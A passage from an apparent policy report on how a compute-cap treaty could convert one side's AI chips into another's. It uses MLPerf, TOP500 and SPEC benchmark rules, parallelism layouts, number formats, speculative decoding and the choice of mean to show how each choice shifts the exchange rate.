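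MLCommons made the balanced starting model by training DeepSeek's published parameters for another 50 steps. Balance helps systems with slow links or little spare memory. But some imbalance remains in the first few steps, and the rules bar submitters from limiting how many tokens an expert accepts to avoid running out of memory. That restriction favors chips with more memory. Submitters whose software differs from the reference implementation may also have to convert the starting parameters to another format. The Llama 3.1 8B test avoids that problem by starting from random parameters.

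The run ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.6 on the validation data. This target doesn't obviously favor one architecture, but a system can reach it very quickly. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 can process 6,338 tokens per second in this test. At that speed, 2,048 of them would process about 4.3 billion tokens in five and a half minutes, which is fewer than 70 training steps. A cluster that breaks down once a day would probably finish such a run without interruption, but it would stop many times during a real run of several weeks. The parties could add a test lasting a few days if they wanted reliability to affect the exchange rate.

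Spreading each layer's experts over 64 GPUs suits systems that can connect at least that many chips with fast links. Limiting each token to four servers helps clusters of eight-GPU servers, but a system that links all 64 GPUs directly needs this limit less.

The reference implementation uses Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge software. For a treaty, each side would need an implementation for its own chips before testing began, and both sides would have to agree that the two versions did the same calculation.

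### Ways to divide the work

Engineers combine five main methods of dividing a training run among chips:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups combine their results once per step.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides the calculations within each layer among several chips. They have to exchange intermediate results several times per layer.
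- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a different set of layers. Each group passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism** puts different experts on different chips. Tokens travel to their experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer.
- **Context parallelism** divides a single long sequence among chips, which exchange information whenever a token needs to consult an earlier part of the sequence.

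NVIDIA published the settings for its 2025 Llama 3.1 405B entry, which ran on 512 GB200 GPUs. The entry used four-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and two-way context parallelism, so one copy of the model occupied 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 GPUs. The cluster held eight copies, each processing 112 sequences per step, for a total batch size of 896 sequences.

Tensor parallelism shows why link speed matters. Suppose four H100s split every layer of Llama 3.1 405B among themselves, and each runs at 400 TFLOP/s. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each chip spends about 12.4 seconds on arithmetic and sends about 200 gigabytes of intermediate results. Sending them takes less than half a second over an H100's fast links, which carry about 450 gigabytes per second. It takes about 4 seconds over a network connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each GPU, which Cisco used in its June 2026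 entries. Unless the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time, the slower connection makes the job take 28% longer. Four H100s could not hold the model, but a pipeline across more chips would divide the arithmetic and the traffic in the same proportion.

In an early MLPerf round, NVIDIA already reported that links inside a server were about ten times faster than the network between servers. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor and expert parallelism on the fast links. Data and pipeline parallelism exchange data less often and usually work well enough over the slower network.

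### How many chips share fast links

An ordinary H100 server joins eight GPUs with fast links, Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. All three can keep four-way tensor parallelism on these links, but they differ more in how much expert parallelism they can keep there. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, one 64-chip group of experts spans eight H100 servers but fits in a single NVL72 with eight GPUs to spare. A CloudMatrix 384 has room for six such groups.

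If the parties instead put each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts on its own chip, the group would fit into a CloudMatrix 384 but not an NVL72. Both layouts are reasonable ways to run the same model, so a negotiator could favor either side by asking for a particular number of chips per group.

Good networks reduce the disadvantage of linking chips in small groups. NVIDIA says that expert traffic between racks comes in bursts and can overload some connections while others have spare capacity. Its network equipment spreads the traffic over all available paths and slows the senders when too many tokens head for one expert. The chips can do other work while the tokens are moving, and NVIDIA improved performance by 8% by overlapping almost all of the expert traffic with arithmetic. An accelerator's rating therefore depends partly on network equipment that the agreement may not count.

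This complicates the choice of unit. The draft treaty discussed earlier counts chips, so the parties would divide a system's measured performance by its number of chips, and they would have to decide whether to count the chips in use or all those installed. Nvidia's 512-GPU entry used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. If A's system did the same, its performance per installed chip would be 11% lower than its performance per chip in use. Counting only the chips in use seems fairer if the owner can use the other eight for other work. If they serve as spares during long training runs, counting all 72 is more realistic.

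A state may also own several kinds of system. Suppose a 910C counts as 0.7 of an H100 in a CloudMatrix 384 and as 0.5 in an eight-chip server, and B keeps 60% of its chips in the larger systems. The average rate is then 0.62. If B moved all its chips into CloudMatrix systems, its real capacity would rise by 13% without adding any chips. The parties could rate each type of system separately, but inspectors would then have to check how the chips were connected as well as count them.

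### How cluster size changes the result

MLPerf publishes finishing times alongside chip counts, and a company can improve its time just by using more chips. Mattson and colleagues found that the fastest entries in MLPerf's second training round used on average 5.5 times as many chips as those in the first, six months earlier. Cost or power might have been a better common scale, but they found no definition that worked for all rented, purchased and experimental systems.

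CoreWeave, an American cloud company, ran the DeepSeek-V3 test on three sizes of GB300 cluster. If GPU-minutes, the number of GPUs multiplied by the time, measure the resources each run used, the work done per GPU falls by nearly a third from the smallest cluster to the largest:

| GPUs | Time (minutes) | GPU-minutes | Work per GPU, compared with 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,346 | 100% |
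| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,657 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,548 | 69% |

CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling", which is fair for the first doubling but overstates the second. If A tested 8,192 GB300s and B tested 2,048 of the same chip, each of B's would count as 1.46 of A's. Under a cap equivalent to one million of A's chips, B could hold only 686,000.

Some of the loss may come from fixed delays. If every run included 0.64 minutes that more GPUs could not shorten, and the rest of the time fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, the first two results would fit exactly. The third run would take 1.87 minutes, a little less than the actual 2.02. A delay that occurs once per run would hardly matter in a run of several weeks, but one that occurs in every step would matter as much as it does in a short run. CoreWeave's summary gives neither the batch sizes nor a breakdown of the time, so we can't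 tell from the figures which kind of delay, if either, caused the loss.

Pipeline parallelism causes one delay of the second kind. At the start of a step, the later stages have to wait for work, and at the end the earlier ones have nothing left to do. In a simple pipeline with p stages that processes m portions of the batch in each step,

idle share of the time = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

In Nvidia's layout for Llama 3.1 405B, p is 8 and m is 112, so the chips would be idle 5.9% of the time. With 8,192 GPUs instead of 512 and the same batch, the cluster would hold 128 copies of the model. Each copy would process only seven portions per step, and the idle share would be 50%. Nvidia reduces the waiting by giving each group of chips eight smaller sets of layers instead of one large set. In theory, this lowers the idle share to 0.8% on 512 GPUs and 11% on 8,192, but the chips have to communicate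 more.

A bigger batch would also keep the pipeline full, but it could require more training examples, as it did for ResNet-50. If a state needs twice as many chips to finish in the same time, it therefore has to let its chips spend more time waiting, train on more examples, or both.

The few results for other companies' chips are consistent with such an effect. Cisco reported scaling efficiency of about 76–80% on language models when it doubled the number of GPUs. Google's Ironwood was worth about one GB300 in the largest clusters, but only 0.8 of one when Google used 2,048 Ironwoods and Nvidia used 1,024 GB300s. Part of that change may have come from the cluster sizes, since the GB300s had the larger cluster in the first comparison and the smaller one in the second. If doubling the number of GB300s to 2,048 had reduced the work per GPU by 10%, the rate at equal cluster sizes would have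 been 0.89.

AMD entered its first multi-server training result, a run of FLUX.1 on 512 MI300Xs with Oracle, only in June 2026. The public results therefore provide much less evidence of how large clusters of other companies' chips perform.

### Which clusters to compare

The parties could give both sides the same number of chips, the same total peak performance or the same amount of power, or require both to finish in the same time.

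The exchange rate is simple to calculate when both clusters have the same number of chips. NVIDIA reported that 512 GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, took 269 minutes on Llama 3.1 405B, while 512 GB200s took 121. One Hopper GPU therefore counts as 0.45 of a GB200. But this method ignores the efficiency lost in a larger cluster, which the slower chip's owner would need to train the same model in the same time.

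The choice matters even if the chips themselves don't change. Suppose B's chip does half the work of a GB300 in a cluster of the same size, has half its peak rate and draws 70% as much power. Suppose too that B's clusters lose efficiency as CoreWeave's did. State A tests 2,048 GB300s, which take 5.54 minutes, under a cap of one million GB300s:

| What both sides have in common | B's test cluster | B's time (minutes) | Exchange rate | B's allowance |
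|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,048 | 11.1 | 0.50 | 2.0 million |
| Power | 2,926 | 8.2 | 0.47 | 2.1 million |
| Total peak performance | 4,096 | 6.2 | 0.45 | 2.2 million |
| Finishing time | about 4,900 | 5.5 | 0.42 | 2.4 million |

The exchange rate is the GPU-minutes that A's cluster uses divided by the GPU-minutes that B's uses. From top to bottom, B's test cluster gets larger and each of its chips does less work. B would therefore argue for equal finishing times, and A for equal chip counts.

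Comparing work per watt instead of work per chip can also reverse a ranking. Krai, a British benchmarking company, compared Nvidia's GH200 with the H200 on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. With equal numbers of GPUs, the GH200s took 30–35% longer, which makes each worth about 0.75 of an H200. But a GH200 drew about 510 watts during training and an H200 about 700, so the GH200 did slightly more work per watt. The two chips would therefore count almost equally under a treaty that limited electricity. The treaty considered here limits chips, so equal power seems the least useful of the four rules.

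Equal finishing time fits a treaty that is mainly about how soon each side could train a very large model. But B will also use many of its chips for inference and smaller training runs, which avoid the efficiency loss of a huge cluster, so applying the 0.42 rate to its whole fleet would give it too many chips. A rate measured at equal chip counts would give B too few chips for very large training runs.

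A practical compromise is to test at least three cluster sizes on each side, for example 512, 2,048 and 8,192 chips, and plot time against chip count. The parties could then read any of the four rates from the same data. They should agree on a rate in advance, because otherwise each side will choose one after seeing the curves. They should also avoid extending the curves far beyond the largest test. Work per GPU fell by 10% in CoreWeave's first doubling and by a further 24% in its second, so a forecast based on the first would have been too optimistic.

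### Fixed layout or each side's best

A parallelism layout designed for one chip can be slow or impossible to run on another. This is the problem with requiring the same settings on both sides, although doing so would make the tests look equal and easy to check. In Nvidia's 512-GPU layout for Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU holds about 12.7 billion parameters. At 2 bytes for each parameter and 4 bytes for the adjustment to it, these fill 76 gigabytes. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes and would also need room for intermediate results, so it would probably fail the test. Its owner could fix this by spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs.

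Memory also matters for chips that can run the fixed layout, though less obviously. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead over the GB200, up to 1.6 times at the same scale, to a larger power budget and more memory. The extra memory lets developers split the model across fewer GPUs, which then spend less time waiting for one another. A test that required both chips to use the GB200's layout would hide part of this advantage.

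Even for Nvidia's own chips, no single layout is best at every size. Nvidia tunes its settings to each cluster and warns that a modified version may not perform as well on another. Balancing the pipeline stages for DeepSeek-V3 improved performance by another 4%. Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE around its own Ascend chips and would be unlikely to accept a layout that an American negotiator had chosen to suit Nvidia's.

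Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Benchmark Overview* includes training of Llama 3.1 405B among its tests for comparing supercomputers. For a baseline result, vendors normally may not change the code, but they may choose how to divide the problem among the processors. The treaty could similarly fix the model, data, quality target and permitted batch sizes, and let each side choose how to divide the work among its accelerators.

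That freedom would also let a state choose a bad layout on purpose. B could spread tensor parallelism across servers, which would leave its chips waiting much of the time. Adapting an MLPerf rule could help. After a first round of submissions, MLPerf lets a company borrow another's batch size, learning rate and similar settings to improve its own result. Under a treaty, A could instead propose layouts to speed up B's chips, and B could do the same for A's. Each side would have to run the other's proposals under observation, and the fastest valid result would count. Ten proposals per side would not cover every layout, but B would have trouble hiding a large loss if A's engineers knew how many chips shared fast links, how much memory each had and how quickly the network could carry data between them.

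## Deciding how much tuning each side may do

Engineers make a model run faster by adjusting parallelism, writing kernels (small programs that perform single operations such as matrix multiplication), and choosing a compiler, number format and batch size. Negotiators have to decide how much of this tuning each side may do before the tests.

Requiring both sides to run identical code favors whichever chip the programmers wrote it for. Kernels for Nvidia's GPUs don't run on Ascend chips, and code that runs on both is usually slow. MLCommons' *Text Summarization using LLAMA2-70b* warns that its reference implementations are in most cases "not best performing" and advises people to benchmark a system with its vendor's own code.

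If each side may tune freely, the test measures the skill of its engineers as well as the performance of its chips. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Inference v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) reports that better kernels raised the throughput of AMD's MI325X by 23% on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. NVIDIA credits a partner, the cloud company Nebius, with the GB300's 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 in six months.

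Suppose A's and B's chips are equally fast when their software is equally good. If tuning by each side's engineers makes A's chip 2.7 times as fast on the test but B's only 1.5 times, B's chip counts as 0.56 of A's, and B may hold 1.8 million chips under a cap equivalent to one million of A's. That rate is accurate on the day of the test, but if B's engineers catch up a year later, B will have 80% more computing capacity than the cap was meant to allow.

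### TOP500: a fixed problem and a free program

TOP500 lets operators replace nearly the whole program. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fixes the mathematical method, called LU factorization with partial pivoting, and the number of operations. For a system of n equations, the machine's speed is

(2/3 × n³ operations) ÷ time,

leaving out some smaller terms.

The operator chooses the number of equations (n), the block size (how large a piece of the problem a processor works on at once) and the process grid (how the pieces are spread over the processors). Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* recommends a problem that fills about 80% of the memory, a block size between 32 and 256, and a nearly square grid. The choice of n alone can greatly change the measured speed. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 35.6 TFLOP/s on about 1.04 million equations, but only half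 that on 265,000.

In return for this freedom, operators have to meet an accuracy check that in practice requires 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500 also bars three shortcuts:

- Strassen's method, which multiplies two matrices with seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. One round of it would make a machine look up to 8/7 times as fast, or 14% faster, because the formula would still credit it with all eight.
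- Solving the equations in a shorter number format and then refining the answer.
- Imitating floating-point arithmetic with integers.

The second and third bans matter most for AI accelerators, which usually do far more arithmetic per second in short number formats than in 64-bit. A treaty that copied these rules would have to pick one format for everybody, and a chip's performance in other formats would not count.

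Older versions of the Linpack test show what happens when the code is frozen. With 100 equations, the tester may not change even a comment in the program. With 1,000 equations, the tester may replace the solver. Netlib lists results for two supercomputers of the 1980s on both tests:

| | 100 equations, fixed code (MFLOP/s) | 1,000 equations, free code (MFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | 275 | 2,144 |
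| NEC SX-2, 1 processor | 46 | 885 |
| SX-2 ÷ Y-MP | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Under a cap of 1,000 Y-MPs, a state could hold nearly 6,000 SX-2s by the first test and about 2,400 by the second. Tuning doesn't explain the whole change, because the second test also uses a larger problem, which suits these vector machines better.

### SPEC: a base result and a peak result

SPEC CPU handles the dilemma by publishing two results. Testers supply their own compiler but, with narrow exceptions, may not change the programs. Under SPEC's 2026 rules, testers producing the base result must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. This result is meant to represent a user who wants speed but doesn't want to spend time tuning individual programs. For the peak result, which is optional, testers may choose settings for each program separately. They may also use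 feedback-directed optimization, which means running a program on sample data and then recompiling it based on how it ran.

SPEC's list of integer speed results includes these two ASUS servers, each with two processors:

| Processor | Base | Peak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 8.46 | 8.96 | 5.9% |
| Intel Xeon 6787P | 7.36 | 7.46 | 1.4% |
| Intel ÷ AMD | 0.87 | 0.83 | |

If a treaty capped each side at the equivalent of one million of the AMD servers, the side with the Intel servers could hold 1.15 million of them using the base results, or 1.20 million using the peak results. The largest gain from base to peak on the list is 12.9%, for a Dell server. Many servers have the same score for both, and one from xFusion scored slightly lower at peak than at base.

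The restricted result still depends on who runs the test. Five companies tested servers with two Xeon 6787Ps and the same number of threads. Their base scores ranged from 6.08 for Cisco to 7.36 for ASUS, a difference of 21%. Differences in memory, power settings and compilers may all have contributed.

SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", optimizations so narrow that they would hardly help any other program. A tester can usually defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up part of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the medians of ten runs with it and ten without. If the optimization works by recognizing a benchmark's name, that demonstration isn't enough by itself, and more subjective criteria apply. Treaty parties could similarly require each side's kernels to speed up some model that isn't on the reference list.

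SPEC also requires the software behind a result to be documented and generally available, a rule that would transfer less well to a treaty. Leading AI companies keep some of their best software private, so results obtained under this rule would understate what their chips do in practice, probably by different amounts on each side.

The gap between results with restricted and unrestricted tuning would also be wider for accelerators than for general-purpose processors. Compilers for general-purpose processors are mature, and peak tuning adds at most 13% on SPEC's list, while new kernels for a single type of model added 23% on AMD's chip.

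### MLPerf: the closed and open divisions

In MLPerf's closed division, MLCommons requires submitters to use the same model as the reference implementation but lets them rewrite the software that runs it. In the open division, they may also use a different model or retrain the original.

AMD used the open division in 2025 to show how much a smaller model could gain. Arunachalam and colleagues removed 26 of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B and measured up to 82% more throughput. Then they removed 42 layers, trained the remaining layers further to recover accuracy, and reached a throughput gain of 90%. If time fell in proportion to the number of layers, the gains would have been 26% and 50%. A smaller model also leaves more memory for users' keys and values, so the chip can serve more users at once. AMD also tuned its software, and the published results don't separate these effects.

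If two chips are identical and only A may prune the model in the first way, the exchange rate for B's chip falls from 1.0 to 0.55. That would be absurd, since B could prune the same model the next day. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* accordingly require anyone who compares results to point out a difference in division. The Decoder raised this problem with AMD's April 2026 open-division result on the Wan 2.2 video model. A treaty should take its exchange rate from tests with closed-division rules.

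### How shorter number formats raise throughput

The closed division still leaves submitters one large choice, which is how to quantize the model, or convert its numbers to a shorter format. They may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. MLCommons supplies calibration data, a sample of inputs that engineers use to choose the scale of the conversion.

AMD's 8-bit format covers the range from −448 to 448. Its software finds the largest number in each table of parameters and scales the table so that this number becomes 448. The 4-bit format, MXFP4, has only 15 distinct values: zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of the last seven. With a single scale for a whole table, most of the parameters might round to zero. The format therefore divides the numbers into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own 8-bit scale, which makes

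(32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per number.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and about 37 in MXFP4. MXFP4 rounds coarsely; a scaled value of 5, for example, has to become 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Models can tolerate this because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

Shorter numbers raise throughput in three ways. The chip reads fewer bytes at each step, it has more memory left for users, and it can do more multiplications per second if it has circuits for the shorter format. A chip without 4-bit circuits can't get the third benefit from 4-bit numbers, but it can still get most of the first two, because software can store the parameters in 4 bits and expand them just before multiplying.

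In AMD's first MXFP4 entry, on Llama 2 70B, the MI355X produced 2.7 times as many tokens as the older MI325X did in an 8-bit format. This factor doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because the MI355X is also a faster chip with more memory bandwidth.

The best format also depends on the model. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists MXFP4 for Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS 120B but a 16-bit format for Wan 2.2. The model file names suggest that AMD used 4-bit parameters for both Llama and GPT-OSS, with 4-bit intermediate results for Llama and 8-bit ones for GPT-OSS. A treaty that allowed only one format for all models would have ruled out at least one of these entries.

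### How accuracy targets limit the choice

MLPerf doesn't prescribe a format. It sets an accuracy target, and submitters can use any format that meets it. For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons requires the following:

| Test | Subject | Attempts per question | Correct answers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5 | 74.95% |
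| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 3 | 84.68% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight attempts at each give 240 answers, of which 199 must be right. The model's answers vary from run to run, and in a sample this small the score could have a standard deviation of up to 2.4 percentage points. A format that lowers accuracy by one point might therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. MLCommons ran the tests several times to find a reliable threshold. A treaty would also need to limit how many times a side may retake the test, since a slightly inaccurate format would pass eventually.

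Because the speed and accuracy tests use different data, a submitter could use precise arithmetic in the accuracy test and faster, less precise arithmetic in the speed test. MLCommons therefore added a check that repeats the GPQA questions in the speed-test configuration. It left out the accuracy test's other two datasets because running all three would take too much computing.

A difference of a few points in the accuracy target could change a chip's measured speed by 80 or 90%. AMD's two pruned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, kept a little over 96% of the reference accuracy. A target of 96% would admit them, if the rules allowed pruning at all, but a target of 99% would probably exclude both.

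### When only one side has 4-bit arithmetic

Accelerators differ in the number formats their circuits support. Huawei's 910C handles 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, but not 8-bit or 4-bit floating point. Nvidia's H100 and H200 support 8-bit floating point but no 4-bit arithmetic, and the newer B200 supports both. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips would run 8-bit floating point at one quadrillion operations per second and MXFP4, a 4-bit format, at two quadrillion. These are the company's own peak figures and are weak evidence of delivered throughput, but the announcement suggests that 4-bit support depends more on a chip's generation than on its country of origin.

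AMD's measurements make it possible to estimate the effect on an exchange rate. On Llama 2 70B, 4-bit matrix multiplications took about 62% of the MI355X's computing time, according to Arunachalam and colleagues. Suppose a rival chip is identical except that it must do these multiplications in 8 bits, at half the speed. For each unit of time the MI355X needs, the rival needs

0.38 + 2 × 0.62 = 1.62.

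The rival chip's exchange rate is 1 ÷ 1.62, or 0.62. If both chips had to use 8 bits, the rate would be 1.0. Under a cap of one million MI355Xs, the rival could therefore have 1 million chips if both sides had to use 8 bits, and 1.62 million otherwise. If the rival's chip were already slower, with a rate of 0.8 in 8 bits, those allowances would be 1.25 million and about 2 million.

The TPP formula would rate both chips the same. Their measured throughput would differ less in decode with few users, because the chips then spend most of their time reading parameters, which the rival can also store in 4 bits.

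The side whose chips lack 4-bit arithmetic has a reason to argue for 4-bit tests, since they make its chips look worse and the exchange rate would then allow it more of them. The other side will prefer 8-bit tests. I think setting an accuracy target is better than choosing either format. If 4-bit arithmetic gives good enough answers, developers will use it, and an exchange rate that ignored it would understate what the newer chip can do. The parties would have to test accuracy separately for training, which usually tolerates rounding errors less well than inference does.

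### Fixing one optimization exactly: speculative decoding

MLPerf regulates speculative decoding far more tightly than number formats. In speculative decoding, a small draft model or an extra part of the main model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first wrong one and adds one of its own. Since decoding is often limited by memory bandwidth, checking several tokens can take little more time than producing one.

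If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and there are k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a).

With three guesses per pass, speculative decoding produces 2.95 tokens per pass at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and 1.88 at a rate of 0.5. If A had the better guesses and B the worse ones, B's chip would be rated at 0.64 of A's even if the two were identical. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, found on AMD GPUs that the effect of speculative decoding on throughput varied with the drafting method, the number of guesses, the model and the workload. A state could also train its draft model on questions like those in the test, which would make its chips look faster than they are in normal use.

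For the interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons removed nearly all of this freedom:

- Anyone who uses speculative decoding must use the official prediction head, the extra part that DeepSeek released with the model.
- The head makes three guesses in a row, with one candidate for each position.
- Submitters may not train the head further, fine-tune it or quantize it.
- They may not manipulate the acceptance rate artificially.
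- The answers must meet the same accuracy targets as in the server test.

Each side remains free to choose its kernels and the main model's number format. The acceptance rate could still differ slightly between two entries, because quantizing the main model can change which guesses it accepts. Inference programs can also differ in how they implement acceptance, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* warns that their results aren't directly comparable for this reason.

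Even equal guesses affect chips differently, because checking them takes extra arithmetic. In the roofline figures for 30 users, a dense 16-bit model and no guesses, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 counts as 1.19 H100s. With three guesses, each pass processes four tokens per user and does about 120 operations per byte. The H20 hits its arithmetic limit of 148 TFLOP/s while the H100 reaches 402 TFLOP/s, so the exchange rate falls to 0.37.

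At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the H20 would produce fewer useful tokens with speculative decoding than without it. If its owner could turn speculative decoding off, each H20 would count as 0.40 of an H100. Under a cap equivalent to one million H100s, the owner could hold 840,000 H20s if the parties banned speculative decoding, 2.5 million if they made it optional and 2.7 million if they made it compulsory. Rules precise enough to make the result repeatable can therefore still favor one side.

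### What to fix and what to leave open

A treaty could combine features of all three benchmarks. Like MLPerf, it would fix the model and the accuracy target and let each side write its own kernels. Like SPEC, it would require two results, one using a number format that both chips support and software that both sides can inspect, and the other using each side's best format and software. Suppose B's chip scores 0.8 on the first test and 0.6 on the second. Both sides then know that differences in formats and tuning lower B's rate by a quarter, and they can agree on a date to test again. As in TOP500, the rules would also list forbidden shortcuts by name.

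The last column of the table shows whose chips are likely to look faster if the parties leave a choice open. Looking faster is a disadvantage under a cap, so it gives that side a reason to tune badly on purpose.

| Freedom | Gained by fixing it | Gained by leaving it open | Whose chips look faster if it is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Both sides run the same steps, which inspectors can check once | Each chip can use the instructions and memory it actually has | The side with more engineers and older software, at present probably the United States |
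| Compiler | Fewer settings that help only the test | Results closer to those of a careful user | The side with the better compiler, though SPEC's gaps are at most 13% |
| Number format | The rate doesn't depend on special circuits | The test includes short formats that developers really use | The side with 4-bit arithmetic, such as the owner of B200s against the owner of 910Cs |
| Parallelism | Tests look equal and are easy to check | Chips with different memory and links can all run the model | The side whose chips the fixed layout would have suited least |
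| Batch size | Nobody can raise throughput by making users wait or by training less efficiently | Each chip can run at its most efficient point | In inference, chips with strong arithmetic and enough memory for many users, such as the H100 against the H20 |

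## Turning several results into one rate

The tests produce a separate result for each workload, but a cap on chips needs one number. Even if both sides accept every measurement, the method of averaging can change one side's allowance by a third.

Suppose chip A scores 100 on a training test and 50 on an inference test, while chip B scores 40 and 60. The scores measure work per second, so B does 0.4 times A's work in training and 1.2 times A's work in inference. These ratios average 0.80, so one B counts as 0.80 of an A. A negotiator could just as reasonably divide A's scores by B's, which gives 2.5 and 0.83, with an average of 1.67. One B then counts as 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.60 of an A. With the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, one B counts as 0.69 of an A whichever way the scores are divided.

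| Average of B's ratios to A | Calculation | Exchange rate | B's allowance under a cap of one million A-chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.4 + 1.2) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 million |
| Geometric mean | √(0.4 × 1.2) | 0.69 | 1.44 million |
| Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/0.4 + 1/1.2) | 0.60 | 1.67 million |

The harmonic mean is what B's negotiator calculated: invert the ratios, average them, and invert the answer.

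### The mix of work behind each mean

Each of these rates is correct for some mix of training and inference. If B splits each second equally between the two tasks, it does 20 units of training and 30 of inference. A would need 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 seconds for the same work, so B is worth 0.80 of A. If A splits each second equally, it does 50 units of training and 25 of inference. B would need 1.25 + 0.42 = 1.67 seconds for that, so B is worth 0.60 of A. The second rate is lower because A's mix contains more training, which B does more slowly than A.

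The geometric mean doesn't correspond to any fixed mix. In this example, 0.69 is the right rate for a workload on which A spends 37% of its time training. If B's engineers doubled its training score to 80, the geometric mean would rise to 0.98, and the implied training share would rise to 45% even though neither state had changed how it used its chips. The advantage of the geometric mean is that doubling either of B's scores raises the rate by the same factor.

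Weights can make the arithmetic and harmonic means agree. On A's mix of work, B spends 75% of its time on training and 25% on inference. The arithmetic mean weighted by those shares is 0.4 × 0.75 + 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.60, the same as the harmonic mean. Lizy John argued in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* (2004) that either mean ranks machines correctly with suitable weights, so the negotiators' real disagreement would be about the weights.

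### The dispute over benchmark averages

Computer scientists have debated these means since the 1980s. Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued for the geometric mean in a 1986 article, *How Not to Lie with Statistics*. *Confusion by All Means* (Iqbal and John, 2010) reports that Fleming and Wallace preferred it because it always ranks machines in the same order.

The arithmetic mean of ratios can depend on which chip is used as the baseline. Suppose the parties divide both chips' scores by those of an old chip that neither side uses, which scores 20 in training and 10 in inference. A's ratios are 5 and 5, B's are 2 and 6, and the averages of 5 and 4 give a rate of 0.80. If the old chip had scored 10 and 30, the averages would be 5.83 and 3, and the rate would be 0.51. B could then hold 1.94 million chips instead of 1.25 million. The geometric mean gives 0.69 in both cases, because the old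 chip's scores cancel.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". He judged a computer by the total time it takes to finish a given set of programs. In his example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
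| Time on program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time on program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations/s) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean makes computer 1 ten times as fast as computer 3, but computer 1 takes 25 times as long to finish. An exchange rate based on that mean would be wrong by a factor of 250. The geometric mean gives computers 1 and 2 the same rating, although computer 2 finishes in a ninth of the time. Only the harmonic mean is consistent with the total time. Smith recalculated an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article and found that the geometric mean ranked the slowest of three processors as the fastest.

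Smith therefore advised adding up the times before comparing machines. For 100 units of each task, A needs 1 + 2 = 3 seconds and B needs 2.5 + 1.67 = 4.17, so B counts as 0.72 of A and its owner may hold 1.39 million chips. But the result depends on how each test defines a unit of work. If the inference test counted tokens in pairs, A would score 25 and B 30, and 100 units of each task would give a rate of 0.86. Smith's programs all did the same kind of floating-point operation, so he could count 100 million of them in each. Generating a token with a small model and training a large one on a token take different amounts of work, so the parties would have to agree on how many of each to include.

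In *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004), the computer designer John Mashey tried to reconcile the competing averages by separating two situations. An owner of a large computer who knows which programs it runs and how often should add up the times. People who don't know the workload can only treat the benchmark programs as a sample from a larger population. For them the geometric mean is a sensible average, provided the ratios are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). In a follow-up, *Summarizing performance is no mean feat* (2005), he called the first approach algebraic and the second statistical.

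Iqbal and John checked the lognormal assumption on SPEC's published results for about 2,100 machines. Only 25% of the results on the integer suite fitted it by one standard statistical test. A single program, libquantum, caused most of the misfit. Compilers could spread it over several processor cores, and all of the top ten machines ran it more than 600 times as fast as the reference machine. When Iqbal and John removed libquantum, 99% of the results fitted.

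One such outlier can noticeably raise a 12-program average. If a machine scores 30 on 11 programs and 600 on the last, its geometric mean is 28% higher, and its arithmetic mean 158% higher, than if it had scored 30 on all of them.

Under a cap, the more worrying outlier is a very low score. Suppose B's chip scores 0.8 on five tests, and its owner then arranges for one of them to run at a tenth of the proper speed:

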